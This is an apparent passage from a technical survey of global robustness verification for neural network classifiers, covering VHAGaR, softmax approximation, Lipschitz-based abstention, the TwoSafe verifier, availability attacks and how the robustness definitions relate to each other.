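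Athavale and colleagues add that the same formula can express fairness if x and x′ are required to differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and be close in everything else. A network is fair above τ if no confident decision would change for a similar person who differs in that attribute. The confidence threshold lets continuous features change the class too, which earlier fairness methods based on categorical features did not allow.

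### How VHAGaR computes the margin

The verifier by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen is called VHAGaR, which is short for Verifier of Hazardous Attacks for proving Global Robustness. The definition of the minimal margin has a condition on every possible input, and optimization software cannot handle that directly. They therefore reverse the problem and look for the most confident input that an attack can still defeat:

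maximize margin(x) over all x in D and all permitted x′ with class(x′) ≠ class(x)

The minimal robust margin is just above the margin the search finds. In the one-input example, the search ends at x = −0.5 and x′ = 0, with a margin of 0.5.

VHAGaR writes this as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables can take only the values 0 and 1. Each ReLU has an input p, an output q and an on/off variable a. If p always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four constraints describe the ReLU exactly:

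q ≥ 0, q ≥ p, q ≤ u·a, q ≤ p − l(1 − a)

The constraints force q to equal p when a = 1 and to equal 0 when a = 0. The program contains two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′. For a given target class, it maximizes m while requiring the original class to score at least m higher than every other class at x and the target class to score highest at x′. VHAGaR solves one such program per target class and takes the largest m.

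Most of the work in VHAGaR goes into making this program faster to solve, since the second copy doubles the number of on/off variables.

**Dependencies between the copies.** Suppose the perturbation blackens one pixel of a 4 × 4 image, and the first layer has four neurons that each take input from part of the image. Three of them don't use that pixel, so their values are the same in both copies and each pair can share an on/off variable. The fourth neuron has a positive weight on the pixel, so blackening it cannot raise the neuron's value. If the neuron is off for the original image, it must be off for the perturbed one. Positive weights carry this ordering into the next layer, and negative weights reverse it. For a shifted image, VHAGaR matches each neuron with the one that receives the same content after the shift. Where these rules do not determine the order, it solves smaller optimization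 problems to find which copy's value is larger.

Any successful attack on an input with margin m proves that the minimal robust margin is above m. An ordinary attack looks for a perturbation that changes the class of a given image. VHAGaR has no given image, so its attack adjusts both the image x and the perturbation to raise the margin at x while keeping the perturbed image x′ in the target class. The search starts from up to 10,000 inputs with widely spread margins, because some of them will probably be close to the answer. In a small worked example, six inputs with margins from 1 to 6 all end up at 2, the true value. Successful attacks also show which ReLUs tend to be on or off, and the solver uses this as a hint about where to start.

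The solver tightens a lower and an upper bound on the true value. New attacks raise the lower bound, and proofs that no stronger attack exists reduce the upper bound. If the user stops the solver early, the true value lies between the two bounds. The upper bound provides the guarantee, since every input with a margin above it keeps its class.

### What VHAGaR found

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons that classify handwritten digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs. They gave the solver three hours for each pair of original and target classes. They compared the results with those of Marabou, a successor to the Reluplex solver, after extending Marabou with a binary search over thresholds.

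The table gives some results for a digit network with 550 neurons, whose largest possible margin is 38.6. All bounds are percentages of that margin, averaged over pairs of classes.

| Perturbation | VHAGaR's bounds | VHAGaR's time | Marabou's bounds | Best attack on 70,000 dataset images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 min | 3–181% | 12% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.1 | 49–59% | 166 min | 17–202% | 18% |
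| Brightness by up to 0.1 | 15–22% | 180 min | 5–233% | 4% |
| Brightness by up to 0.25 | 29–31% | 94 min | 4–300% | 6% |
| Black 5 × 5 square in the corner | 9% | 0.8 min | 4–300% | 0% |
| Black 9 × 9 square near the centre | 36% | 1.2 min | 10–195% | 9% |
| Shift by 1 to 3 pixels each way | 93% | 3.8 min | 5–212% | 19% |
| Rotation by 10° | 80–81% | 1.6 min | 33–155% | 11% |

VHAGaR found a nearly exact answer within a few minutes in half of these cases. It had the most trouble when every pixel could change independently and when brightness could vary over a range. Larger networks did not always take longer. For changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the search finished in 4.9 minutes on the 2,077-neuron network, with both bounds at 25%, but ran out of time on the 550-neuron network.

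Across all experiments in Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's main comparison, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. They do not state the unit, but it appears to be the margin, a difference between two scores. Converting the percentages in their main results back to scores gives average gaps of about 1.8 and 170, which are closer to the reported figures than the averages in percentage points, about 3 and 212.

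An average in these units gives the most weight to networks with large scores. The largest possible margin is 147 in the 2,077-neuron network and 3.3 in one of the smaller ones. The comparison also makes Marabou's gap look larger than necessary. Its average upper bound was above 100% of the largest possible margin for every network and perturbation, and any bound above 100% could be replaced with 100%, since no input has a larger margin. But a bound of 100% or more guarantees nothing, so Marabou's averages are not useful guarantees in any of these cases. VHAGaR's average upper bound was 37% of the largest margin, and it was about 130 times faster.

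Three rows in the full results for the 550-neuron network look wrong. For example, when an attacker can set the pixels in a square of up to 3 × 3 near the centre, Marabou's lower bound is 24% but VHAGaR's upper bound is 13%. These bounds cannot both be right if they describe the same average. The averages may cover different pairs of classes, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not discuss the discrepancy.

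Sampling was about 116 times faster than VHAGaR, but it gives only lower bounds. The last column of the table shows the highest confidence among the dataset images that an attack defeated. On average, VHAGaR's lower bound was 9.2 times higher than this figure. It was 25.6 times higher than the result from random images, although that comparison is not quite fair, because the random method averages over its samples while VHAGaR searches for the worst case. An engineer who relied on dataset images would conclude that a margin of 11% protects against a 10° rotation, but the true threshold is about 80%, which no dataset image reaches.

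The results for shifts and rotations surprised Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, since people hardly notice these changes. Even a rotation of 1° requires a margin of at least 71%. This may be because the search includes meaningless patterns of pixels as well as digits, and a slight rotation of a fine-grained pattern can change nearly every pixel. The experiments don't test this explanation.

Other results are closer to what one would expect. For brightness changes of up to 0.1, the minimal margin was 22% for a 100-neuron network trained with adversarial examples and 36% for its counterpart trained without them. In another experiment, the attacker could change one 4 × 4 square at a time, and a minimal margin was computed for each position. The network was most vulnerable near the centre, where the digit is, but changing some background patches could also change the class.

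Comparisons with simpler versions of VHAGaR suggest that the dependencies account for most of the speedup. For a black 3 × 3 square on the 550-neuron network, the basic program had only narrowed the answer to between 4% and 24% after three hours. With the dependencies, it found the answer, 9%, in under a minute, and adding the attacks did not change the time. On average, the full version was 78.6 times faster than the basic program and 1.7 times faster than the version without attacks.

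### Fitting softmax into a verifier

VHAGaR can express the margin exactly because subtraction is linear. Softmax contains exponentials, but Marabou, which Athavale and colleagues used in 2024, accepts only piecewise linear functions, so they approximated softmax in two steps.

With n classes and scores z₁, …, zₙ, the probability of class i can be written as

softmax(z)ᵢ = S(zᵢ − log Σ e^(zⱼ)), with the sum over all j ≠ i

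where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function. The logarithm of the sum is at least the largest of the other scores, and it exceeds that score by at most log(n − 1). For the predicted class, zᵢ minus the largest other score is the margin m. It follows that

S(m − log(n − 1)) ≤ confidence ≤ S(m)

With three classes and a margin of 2, the confidence lies between 0.787 and 0.881. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the lower value, and scores of 2, 0 and −10 give almost exactly the upper one.

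The lower limit in the published paper has a plus sign in front of log(n − 1). This must be a mistake, because for scores of 2, 0 and 0 the printed formula gives 0.937, which is higher than both the true confidence of 0.787 and the upper limit. The error calculation in the paper's appendix works only with a minus sign, so the mistake did not affect the theorem. The sign makes no difference for two classes, because log(1) is 0.

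In the second step, Athavale and colleagues replace the sigmoid curve with 35 straight segments. The largest error of this replacement is δ, which they set to 0.005.

To bound the total error, write α for e^(−m). The upper and lower limits on the confidence are then 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + (n − 1)α). Their difference is largest when α = 1/√(n − 1), and adding the error from the segments gives

b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

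To prove class stability for inputs with confidence above τ, the verifier checks the approximate network above τ − b, because the approximation can underestimate the confidence. The theorem also requires the approximate confidence to be above 0.5, so the proof covers every input above τ only if τ is greater than 0.5 + b.

| Classes | Error bound b with δ = 0.005 | τ must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.51 |
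| 3 | 0.182 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.343 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.510 | no possible value |

This explains why Athavale and colleagues limit the method to networks with two to five outputs. The theorem could not certify a digit classifier at any threshold, partly because b is the worst-case error over all margins. With three classes, the worst case occurs at a margin of only 0.35, and the actual error at high confidence is much smaller.

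### Proofs on credit and reoffending data

Athavale and colleagues trained four networks, each with up to 50 neurons, on tables of data about people. The clearest robustness result was for German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants whom the network classifies as good or bad risks. They tried input distances from 0.001 to 1 and confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. They found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved that the class never changes at thresholds above 0.75, even at the larger distances. A binary search found the same threshold of 0.75, to the nearest 0.05, in 45 seconds.

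For two classes, a confidence of 0.75 corresponds to a margin of about 1.1. The paper describes the two-class approximation as free of error, but its formula still includes 2δ, so a check at 0.75 strictly proves the property only for confidences above 0.76. This difference of 0.01 hardly matters because the search uses steps of 0.05.

The other three networks passed at every confidence above 0.5, but this may not be a better result than the one for German Credit. Two of them have only two classes, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and whether a law student will pass the bar exam. With two classes, every input except an exact tie has a confidence above 0.5, so the threshold excludes almost nothing, and the property is nearly the same as requiring robustness at every input. By the stepping argument given at the start, a network can satisfy that requirement only if its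 class does not change with its continuous inputs (or changes only across a region of exact ties wider than ε). Taken literally, the proofs suggest that the classes these two networks predict depend only on the categorical features, which would make the networks robust but not very interesting tests of the definition.

The fairness tests used German Credit and COMPAS. COMPAS comes from a commercial tool that judges and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On German Credit, Athavale and colleagues proved fairness above a confidence of 0.5 for gender and for age, in about ten seconds each. On COMPAS, they found counterexamples for gender at every confidence threshold.

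For ethnicity on COMPAS, they found counterexamples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 but reported a proof at 0.999, which took 171 minutes. They ran the real network on one counterexample and measured a confidence of 0.969. They concluded that the network is fair above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, and left the range in between undecided.

The counterexample is valid because it comes from the real network. The network assigned different classes to two people who differed in ethnicity but were otherwise similar, with almost 97% confidence for one of them. This is a serious fairness failure, and no ordinary confidence threshold would have prevented it.

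The proof above 0.999 is harder to accept. Because the COMPAS network has three classes, the paper's procedure would subtract 0.171, which leaves out most of the sigmoid error, and check the approximate network at 0.828. But an input with a real confidence of 0.969 has an approximate confidence of at least about 0.93, so a check at 0.828 should have found the same counterexample and failed. Perhaps the verifier ran at 0.999 instead. That would prove the result only if the approximation never underestimated the confidence, and the sigmoid error of 0.005 alone is five times the distance from 0.999 to 1.

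The 2024 experiments favour the margin as the quantity to verify. VHAGaR handled ten classes and up to 2,077 neurons without approximating the confidence, while the softmax method handled only much smaller networks with at most five classes. However, a probability is easier to interpret than a difference between scores, and a threshold of 0.75 has the same form for every network.

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues returned to the softmax version with a faster verifier. They reported that networks that seem secure can fail this definition, because a confident input may have a neighbour that the network assigns to another class with very little confidence. They proposed a weaker variant that counts a pair as a violation only when both predictions are confident.

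## Global robustness as agreement between accepted predictions

Many systems do not act on every prediction. A lender, for instance, might let a network decide the clear cases and have an employee decide the rest. A wrong prediction with low confidence does little harm in such a system because nobody acts on it. The agreement property therefore requires two nearby inputs to have the same class only if the classifier accepts both.

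### One property from two papers

Leino and colleagues add a class ⊥ to the classifier, which means that it declines to predict. If F(x) is the classifier's answer, including ⊥, their 2021 definition is:

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x) = F(x′), or F(x) = ⊥, or F(x′) = ⊥

A classifier can satisfy this definition and still assign inputs to more than one class. A sequence of inputs, each within ε of the previous one, can go from one class to another as long as the classifier outputs ⊥ for at least one input in between.

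The weaker variant that Athavale and colleagues proposed in 2026 uses a confidence threshold instead of ⊥:

for all x, x′ in D with |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i: confidence(x) > τ and confidence(x′) > τ ⟹ class(x) = class(x′)

They call this property symmetric, because both inputs have to be confident, and they call class stability asymmetric.

The two definitions coincide if the classifier abstains exactly when its confidence is τ or lower. "Neither answer is ⊥" then means the same as "both confidences are above τ", so the two formulas are equivalent for the same inputs and distances. Athavale and colleagues present their definition as new and do not cite the 2021 paper. Leino and colleagues design a rule for abstaining that guarantees the property, whereas Athavale and colleagues start from a finished network and a chosen threshold and try to prove that the property holds.

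With τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the one-input network with scores x and 0 satisfies agreement but not class stability. The confidence is above 0.75 when |x| is above ln 3, or about 1.10, so confident inputs of class A are above ln 3 and those of class B are below −ln 3. Agreement holds because any two confident inputs with different classes are more than 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 apart, and a change of 1.5 cannot lead from one to the other. Class stability fails because the input 1.1 has class A, with a confidence just above 0.75, and a change of 1.5 moves it to −0.4, which has class B.

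The confidence at −0.4 is only 0.60. Athavale and colleagues argue that such a case need not count as a failure. In their example, a network is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, and after a few pixels change, it is 60% confident that the picture shows a cat. If the system rejects every prediction below 80%, nobody will act on the cat prediction.

A classifier that always abstains also has the agreement property, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge. They discourage abstention in training by never treating the abstention output, ⊥, as the correct answer, and they evaluate the trained classifier by certified accuracy, which abstaining can only lower.

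### Building ⊥ from Lipschitz bounds

Leino and colleagues give ⊥ a score of its own, and the classifier abstains unless another class scores higher. The calculation for an input x takes four steps:

1. Before deployment, compute a number Kᵢ for each class i that limits how fast its score can change anywhere. They use the product of the layer norms under the ℓ₂ norm.
2. Run the network on x and call the top class j.
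3. For every other class i, calculate scoreᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε. Within a distance of ε, the score of i can rise by at most Kᵢε and the score of j can fall by at most Kⱼε, so this number adds both worst cases to the rival's score.
4. The largest of these numbers is the score of ⊥.

If the classifier accepts x, then x is locally robust at distance ε. To prove this, take any x′ within ε of x and any rival class i:

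scoreᵢ(x′) ≤ scoreᵢ(x) + Kᵢε ≤ score⊥(x) − Kⱼε < scoreⱼ(x) − Kⱼε ≤ scoreⱼ(x′)

Class j therefore still has the highest score at x′.

In the one-input network, K is 1 for class A and 0 for class B. With ε = 0.75, ⊥ scores 0.75 when x is positive, so the classifier accepts class A only when x is above 0.75. By the same calculation, it accepts class B only when x is below −0.75.

This construction uses a limit on output change only as a way to guarantee that the classes of accepted predictions agree. A network whose scores change sharply with the input can still satisfy the agreement property, but it has to abstain more often.

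Limiting each score separately can make the classifier abstain more often than necessary, because the class depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose the two scores are 3x and 2x. Their difference is x, so the classes are the same as before, but K₁ + K₂ is now 5 and the classifier abstains whenever |x| ≤ 5ε. Leino and colleagues tighten this by replacing Kᵢ + Kⱼ with a limit on how fast the difference between the two scores can change. That limit is 1 here, so the classifier abstains only when |x| ≤ ε.

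Because ⊥ is an additional output, ordinary training methods work on the extended network. Training encourages small Lipschitz bounds relative to the margins on the training data. The trained network certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for a method that computes a separate Lipschitz bound around each image. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, took more than ten hours. Whether one global bound allows enough accuracy is disputed.

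### The midpoint argument

The proof above covers one accepted input at a time, so it does not establish agreement between pairs. Leino and colleagues therefore run the check at half the distance. If the classifier abstains unless it can certify local robustness at ε/2, any two accepted inputs within ε of each other get the same class.

For the proof, let x and x′ be two accepted inputs at most ε apart. Their midpoint m = (x + x′)/2 is at most ε/2 from each of them. Both inputs are locally robust at ε/2, so the underlying network gives m the same class as x and the same class as x′. Therefore x and x′ have the same class, whether or not the classifier would accept m.

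The same reasoning works for confidence thresholds. If the domain is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then class stability at distance ε and threshold τ implies agreement at distance 2ε and the same τ. Two confident inputs at most 2ε apart have a midpoint within ε of both. By stability, the midpoint has the same class as each input, so the two inputs have the same class. In the one-input network with τ = 0.75, class stability holds for every ε up to ln 3 and agreement for every ε up to 2 ln 3, so the factor of two cannot be improved in general.

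The domain has to be convex so that the midpoint is an input the guarantee covers. Suppose we remove the inputs strictly between −1 and 1 from the example and set τ = 0.7, so that every remaining input is confident. The nearest inputs with different classes are −1 and 1, which are 2 apart, so class stability holds at ε = 1.5 but agreement fails at 3. Categorical features cause the same problem because there is no midpoint between two occupations. The argument still works for two inputs with the same categories if their other features vary over a convex region.

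### Errors in the Lipschitz estimates

The ⊥ construction is safe only if the Lipschitz bounds are not too small. Leino and colleagues estimate each layer's norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose, then measures how much the matrix stretches the result. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, point out that the estimate approaches the norm from below. The norm is the largest stretch of any vector, so no single vector's stretch can exceed it.

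For example, a layer that doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged has a norm of 2. Starting from (1, 1), the power method estimates this norm as 1.581, then 1.955, then 1.997, but if it started from (0, 1), it would give 1 forever. Leino and colleagues run the method only briefly at each training step, where they accept that the result may not be an upper bound, and run it to convergence before certifying anything. Running it to convergence usually makes the error small, but it does not prove that the estimate is an upper bound.

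Tobler and colleagues replaced the power method with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then takes further roots to undo the repeated squaring. For the same layer, the bound is 2.236 with no iterations, 2.031 after one and 2.001 after two. Stopping early loosens the bound, so the classifier abstains more often than necessary, but it never accepts an input that it should reject.

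They also found three flaws in the published code:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a small constant when rescaling the vector in the power method. For layers with very small weights, this made the estimated norm too low.
- If several classes tied for the highest score, the code ignored all of them when it calculated the score of ⊥. It therefore certified inputs whose scores were all equal, at any ε, although such inputs lie exactly on a decision boundary.
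- Rounding could reduce the Lipschitz bound to 0 for networks with extremely small weights.

To exploit the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained a digit network without robustness training. They then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The original code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58 for the resulting network. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the code had certified all 8,682. Someone could publish such a network online as robust, and it would pass the standard check.

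Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about code. They proved that the program certifies an output only if the output is locally robust, taking a few standard facts about matrices as axioms. The program calculates with exact fractions where rounding could make a bound too small. They tested it on networks they had trained with the method of Leino and colleagues.

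| Dataset | ε | Accuracy | Certified by the verified program | Certified by the original code | Certified accuracy (verified program) | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.76% | 95.40% | 17 min |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 83.70% | 79.54% | 20 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 46.42% | 35.95% | 19 h |

With its safer bounds, the verified program still certifies almost as many images as the original code. The bounds are also fairly tight. On MNIST, attacks failed to change the class for 97.46% of the test images, so the program unnecessarily rejected at most 1.72% of the images. Once the bounds are computed, each check takes about 8 milliseconds.

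The proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants b in each layer), and it assumes that the network itself calculates with exact real numbers. In practice, networks round at every step, so the proven result may not hold for the running system.

### Checking pairs with TwoSafe

A fixed confidence threshold does not guarantee that a network has the agreement property, so the property must be proved. Athavale and colleagues built a verifier called TwoSafe to do this, and it can also check class stability. TwoSafe represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points reached by starting at a centre and adding between −1 and 1 times each of several fixed vectors. Applying a weighted sum to a zonotope gives exactly another zonotope. A ReLU whose input could be positive or negative has to be approximated, which adds a new vector to account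 for the error.

TwoSafe tracks one zonotope for x, one for x′ and one for their difference, which gives tighter bounds for the same reason as in the twin-network method.

The harder problem was how to describe all the pairs at the start. Take one input that ranges from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.1. The method, called a differential halo zonotope, writes the pair as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

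x − x′ = 0.05b − 0.05c

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared number a places both inputs near a common point, and b and c move each of them at most ε/2 away from it, much as in the midpoint argument. These formulas cover every pair between 0 and 1 that is at most 0.1 apart, and no other pairs.

Simpler encodings of the two inputs fail. If both inputs depend only on a, they are always equal, and the proof misses every nonzero perturbation. If each input has its own independent number, the two can be as much as 1 apart, which makes the bounds much too loose. If x′ is x plus 0.1b, x′ can range from −0.1 to 1.1, and the verifier may report counterexamples outside the domain.

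A confidence above τ requires the top class to lead every other class by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is ln 3 for τ = 0.75. For each pair of different classes j and k, TwoSafe uses linear programming at the output to check whether j could have this lead in the first run while k has it in the second. Agreement holds if this is impossible for every pair. To check class stability instead, TwoSafe lowers the required lead in the second run to 0.

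With three or more classes, some inputs have the required lead without reaching the required confidence. For five classes and τ = 0.9, the required lead is ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and an input with exactly that lead can have confidence as low as 0.69. A successful proof therefore covers more inputs than the definition requires. When a proof fails, TwoSafe runs the real network on any suspected counterexample before reporting it.

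If TwoSafe can neither prove the property nor find a counterexample, it splits the problem in two by dividing the range of a, b or c. Splitting a at 0 gives one part with inputs from 0 to 0.55 and another with inputs from 0.45 to 1, and every permitted pair is in at least one of them. Cutting the input range itself at 0.5 would lose pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52, which lie on opposite sides of the cut.

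### Results on four networks

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks, with a limit of two hours per problem:

- **Law**, the bar exam network from the 2024 tests, has 4 inputs and 7 ReLUs.
- **LHC** classifies particles at CERN in real time. It has 16 inputs, 80 ReLUs and 5 classes.
- **ACAS Xu**, the aircraft collision avoidance network, has 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs and 5 classes.
- **HAR** recognizes activities such as walking and standing from 561 sensor values. It has 500 ReLUs and 6 classes.

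| Network | ε | τ | Class stability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1.45 s | proved, 1.99 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.7 | out of time | out of time |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | out of time | proved, 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.70 s | proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | out of time | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
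| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.40 s | proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | out of time | out of time |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | out of time | proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved, 2.50 s | proved, 7.24 s |

The 2024 method by Athavale and colleagues handled Law but none of the larger networks. It ran out of memory on HAR. On LHC, it either ran out of time or reported counterexamples, and the counterexamples that contradicted a TwoSafe proof were false. TwoSafe proved its HAR results without splitting, whereas checking agreement on ACAS Xu at ε = 0.001 took between 2,838 and 168,798 splits. Athavale and colleagues note that HAR was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make some other verification problems easier.

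Agreement is the weaker property, but it was not always faster to prove. On HAR at ε = 0.001, proving it took about eight times as long as proving class stability. Some of that work was also unnecessary. All four domains are convex boxes, so by the midpoint argument, each proof of class stability also proves agreement at twice the distance. For HAR at τ = 0.99, the stability proof at 0.01 gives agreement at 0.02, a larger distance than the separate agreement proof covers.

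The counterexample for HAR at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6 is a pair of nearby inputs that the network assigns to different classes, both with confidence above 0.6. The pair violates class stability as well as agreement between accepted predictions, so both properties are false at these settings. Athavale and colleagues describe the class stability result as inconclusive because their check ran out of memory.

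The experiments give only weak support for the claim that class stability is too strict. In three rows, TwoSafe proved agreement but ran out of time on class stability, which might hold there too. No row has class stability known to be false and agreement known to be true. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier's limits could explain the difference. The results show that agreement is sometimes easier to verify, which is a practical advantage even if both properties hold.

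The ACAS Xu results are the least certain. TwoSafe guards against vacuous proofs by checking whether the network is confident at the centres of the zonotopes. This check found confident inputs for the other three networks but not for ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu proofs also cover only part of the operating range, because three of the five inputs are restricted to narrow bands.

### Forced abstention and human review

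The agreement property does not limit how easily an attacker can make the classifier abstain. In the one-input network with τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, an attacker can lower the confidence below the threshold for any accepted input between −2.60 and 2.60. For the input 1.1, a change of 0.002 is enough.

Class stability does not prevent this either. At ε = 1, the same network has class stability, but an attacker can move an input from 1.1 to 0.1. The class stays A, but the confidence drops to 0.52, so a system that rejects uncertain predictions would reject this one.

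*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) treats forced abstention as a security problem. When a classifier abstains, a fallback, possibly a person, has to make the decision. An attacker who can consistently trigger abstentions can effectively switch the network off. The paper concludes that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, because tests on ordinary data make abstentions look rarer than they would be under attack. It demonstrates the attack with backdoors, where the attacker interferes with training so that a chosen pattern in the input causes an abstention. Backdoors are a stronger attack than small changes to the input of an honestly trained network, so the experiments do not show how often the weaker attack would succeed.

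In reply to the objection, Athavale and colleagues argue that a low confidence score can trigger a warning and a manual check. Rejecting uncertain predictions is already a common way to limit risk. This answer is reasonable for a loan application, since a delay usually does less harm than a wrong decision. It is much less convincing for two of their own test networks, because nobody can review particle collisions in real time, and a pilot who needs a collision warning cannot wait for a manual check.

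Reviewers may also have to handle many inputs when there is no attacker. The verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues would abstain on about 4% of the MNIST test images, 16% of the Fashion-MNIST images and 54% of the CIFAR-10 images, leaving those decisions to reviewers.

The 2021 paper on availability attacks calls for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force abstention. Lipschitz bounds can provide such a guarantee for known inputs. If a classifier normally certifies at distance ε and an input x also passes the check at 2ε, the top class leads each rival by more than 2(Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε. A change of at most ε can reduce that lead by at most (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε, so the classifier will accept every input within ε of x. An operator could therefore report the share of test images that pass at 2ε as the share for which no permitted change can cause the classifier to abstain. This figure doesn't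 cover images outside the test set, and inputs close to a decision boundary will always fail the check.

Human review does not help when an attack instead turns a low-confidence prediction into a confident one. Suppose the original input is −0.4, which the one-input network assigns to class B with a confidence of 0.60, so the system would send it to a person. An attacker who adds 1.5 gets 1.1, which the system accepts as class A without review. In lending, an applicant classified as a bad risk with low confidence could change a few details and get a confident approval. The agreement property permits this because the original prediction was not confident. Class stability at the same settings would rule it out, since the prediction for the altered input is confident and a nearby input has a different class.

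## What each definition implies about the others

The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues left open how the existing definitions relate to each other. Most of these relations have short proofs. A limit on output change implies class stability, and class stability implies agreement, if the thresholds are high enough. The reverse implications do not hold.

### From bounded outputs to stable classes

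Suppose no score moves by more than Δ between any two inputs within ε of each other. Take an input x of class j with a margin above 2Δ, any permitted x′ and any rival class i:

scoreⱼ(x′) ≥ scoreⱼ(x) − Δ > scoreᵢ(x) + Δ ≥ scoreᵢ(x′)

If perturbing an input by at most ε changes each class score by at most Δ, then every input whose margin (the gap between its two highest scores) is above 2Δ keeps its class. In a network with Lipschitz constant K, each score changes by at most Kε, so the same holds for margins above 2Kε.

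The factor of 2 accounts for the top score falling while a rival's score rises. If a one-input network has scores x and −x and ε = 0.5, each score can change by 0.5, so the input 0.5, whose margin is 1, can reach the tie at 0. The rule is exact for this network. If the scores are instead x and 0, Δ is still 0.5, but the second score never changes, so the smallest robust margin is 0.5, half of what the rule requires. Bounding the change in the difference between the scores, as Leino and colleagues do in their tighter construction, removes this overestimate.

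A limit on output change gives an upper bound on the minimal robust margin, though not the margin itself. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's objection that such a limit cannot show whether the class changes is therefore too strong.

For example, the 2022 twin-network paper by Wang and colleagues gives a certified bound of 1.521 on the change in one digit's score. If the other nine scores had the same bound, every image with a margin above 3.042 would keep its class, including every image with a confidence above 95.5%. That guarantee is usable, but the bounds for the other digits may be worse.

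A limit on probabilities gives a simpler rule. If every softmax probability changes by less than Δ, an input with confidence above 0.5 + Δ keeps a probability above 0.5 for its class, so no other class can overtake it. With Δ = 0.1, no prediction with confidence above 60% can change class. In the one-input network at ε = 0.5, the largest change in probability is 0.124, so the rule guarantees a stable class above a confidence of 0.624, close to the true threshold of 0.622.

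Requiring confidence above 0.5 + Δ can be too cautious when there are many classes. A prediction with 40% confidence and a runner-up at 10% cannot change class when Δ = 0.1, because the top class stays above 30% and no rival reaches 20%. If Δ is 0.5 or more, no input can exceed this threshold, so the guarantee is vacuous.

A limit on how much probabilities can change also restricts forced abstention, which class stability does not. Suppose a system accepts predictions with probability above τ, where τ is at least 0.5, and nearby inputs differ in probability by at most Δ. If an input's prediction is above τ + Δ, nearby inputs are also accepted with the same class. The gap between the two thresholds is necessary because, if every input near an accepted one had to be accepted with the same class, the earlier stepping argument would force a network that accepted a single input to give its class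 to the whole connected domain.

Chen and colleagues defined both kinds of property for their security classifiers. Under their stability property, setting one low-cost feature to any value changes the score by at most c. These classifiers only compare one score with 0, so there is no rival score that could rise, and the factor of 2 is not needed. A site with a score of at least c is therefore still classified as malicious after one such feature changes. If k features change, a score of at least kc guarantees the same result. At their threshold score of 3.89, a limit of 1.9 per feature would guarantee it for changes to two low-cost features but not three.

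### Stable classes do not limit the scores

A modified version of the one-input network has a first score that rises steeply far from the boundary. This score equals x up to x = 3, rises from 3 to 53 with slope 50 between x = 3 and x = 4, and then stays at 53. The second score is still 0, so the class still changes only at x = 0.

At ε = 0.1, the first score can change by 5, so the general rule requires a margin above 10. Only inputs above 3.14 have such a margin. They make up 19% of the domain from −5 to 5, and none of them belongs to class B. But the true minimal robust margin is 0.1, and the inputs that meet it, those at least 0.1 from the boundary, make up 98% of the domain. If the slope were 5,000 instead of 50, the rule would require a margin above 1,000, but the minimal margin would still be 0.1. So even a very small minimal margin doesn't limit how much the output can change.

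This result depends on whether the limit applies to scores or probabilities. At x = 3 the softmax confidence is already 0.953, so the jump can raise it by less than 0.05. The largest change in probability anywhere is about 0.047, and the probability rule protects all inputs with confidence above 0.547, or about 96% of the domain. For this network, limiting probabilities instead of scores removes nearly all of the gap between the two families.

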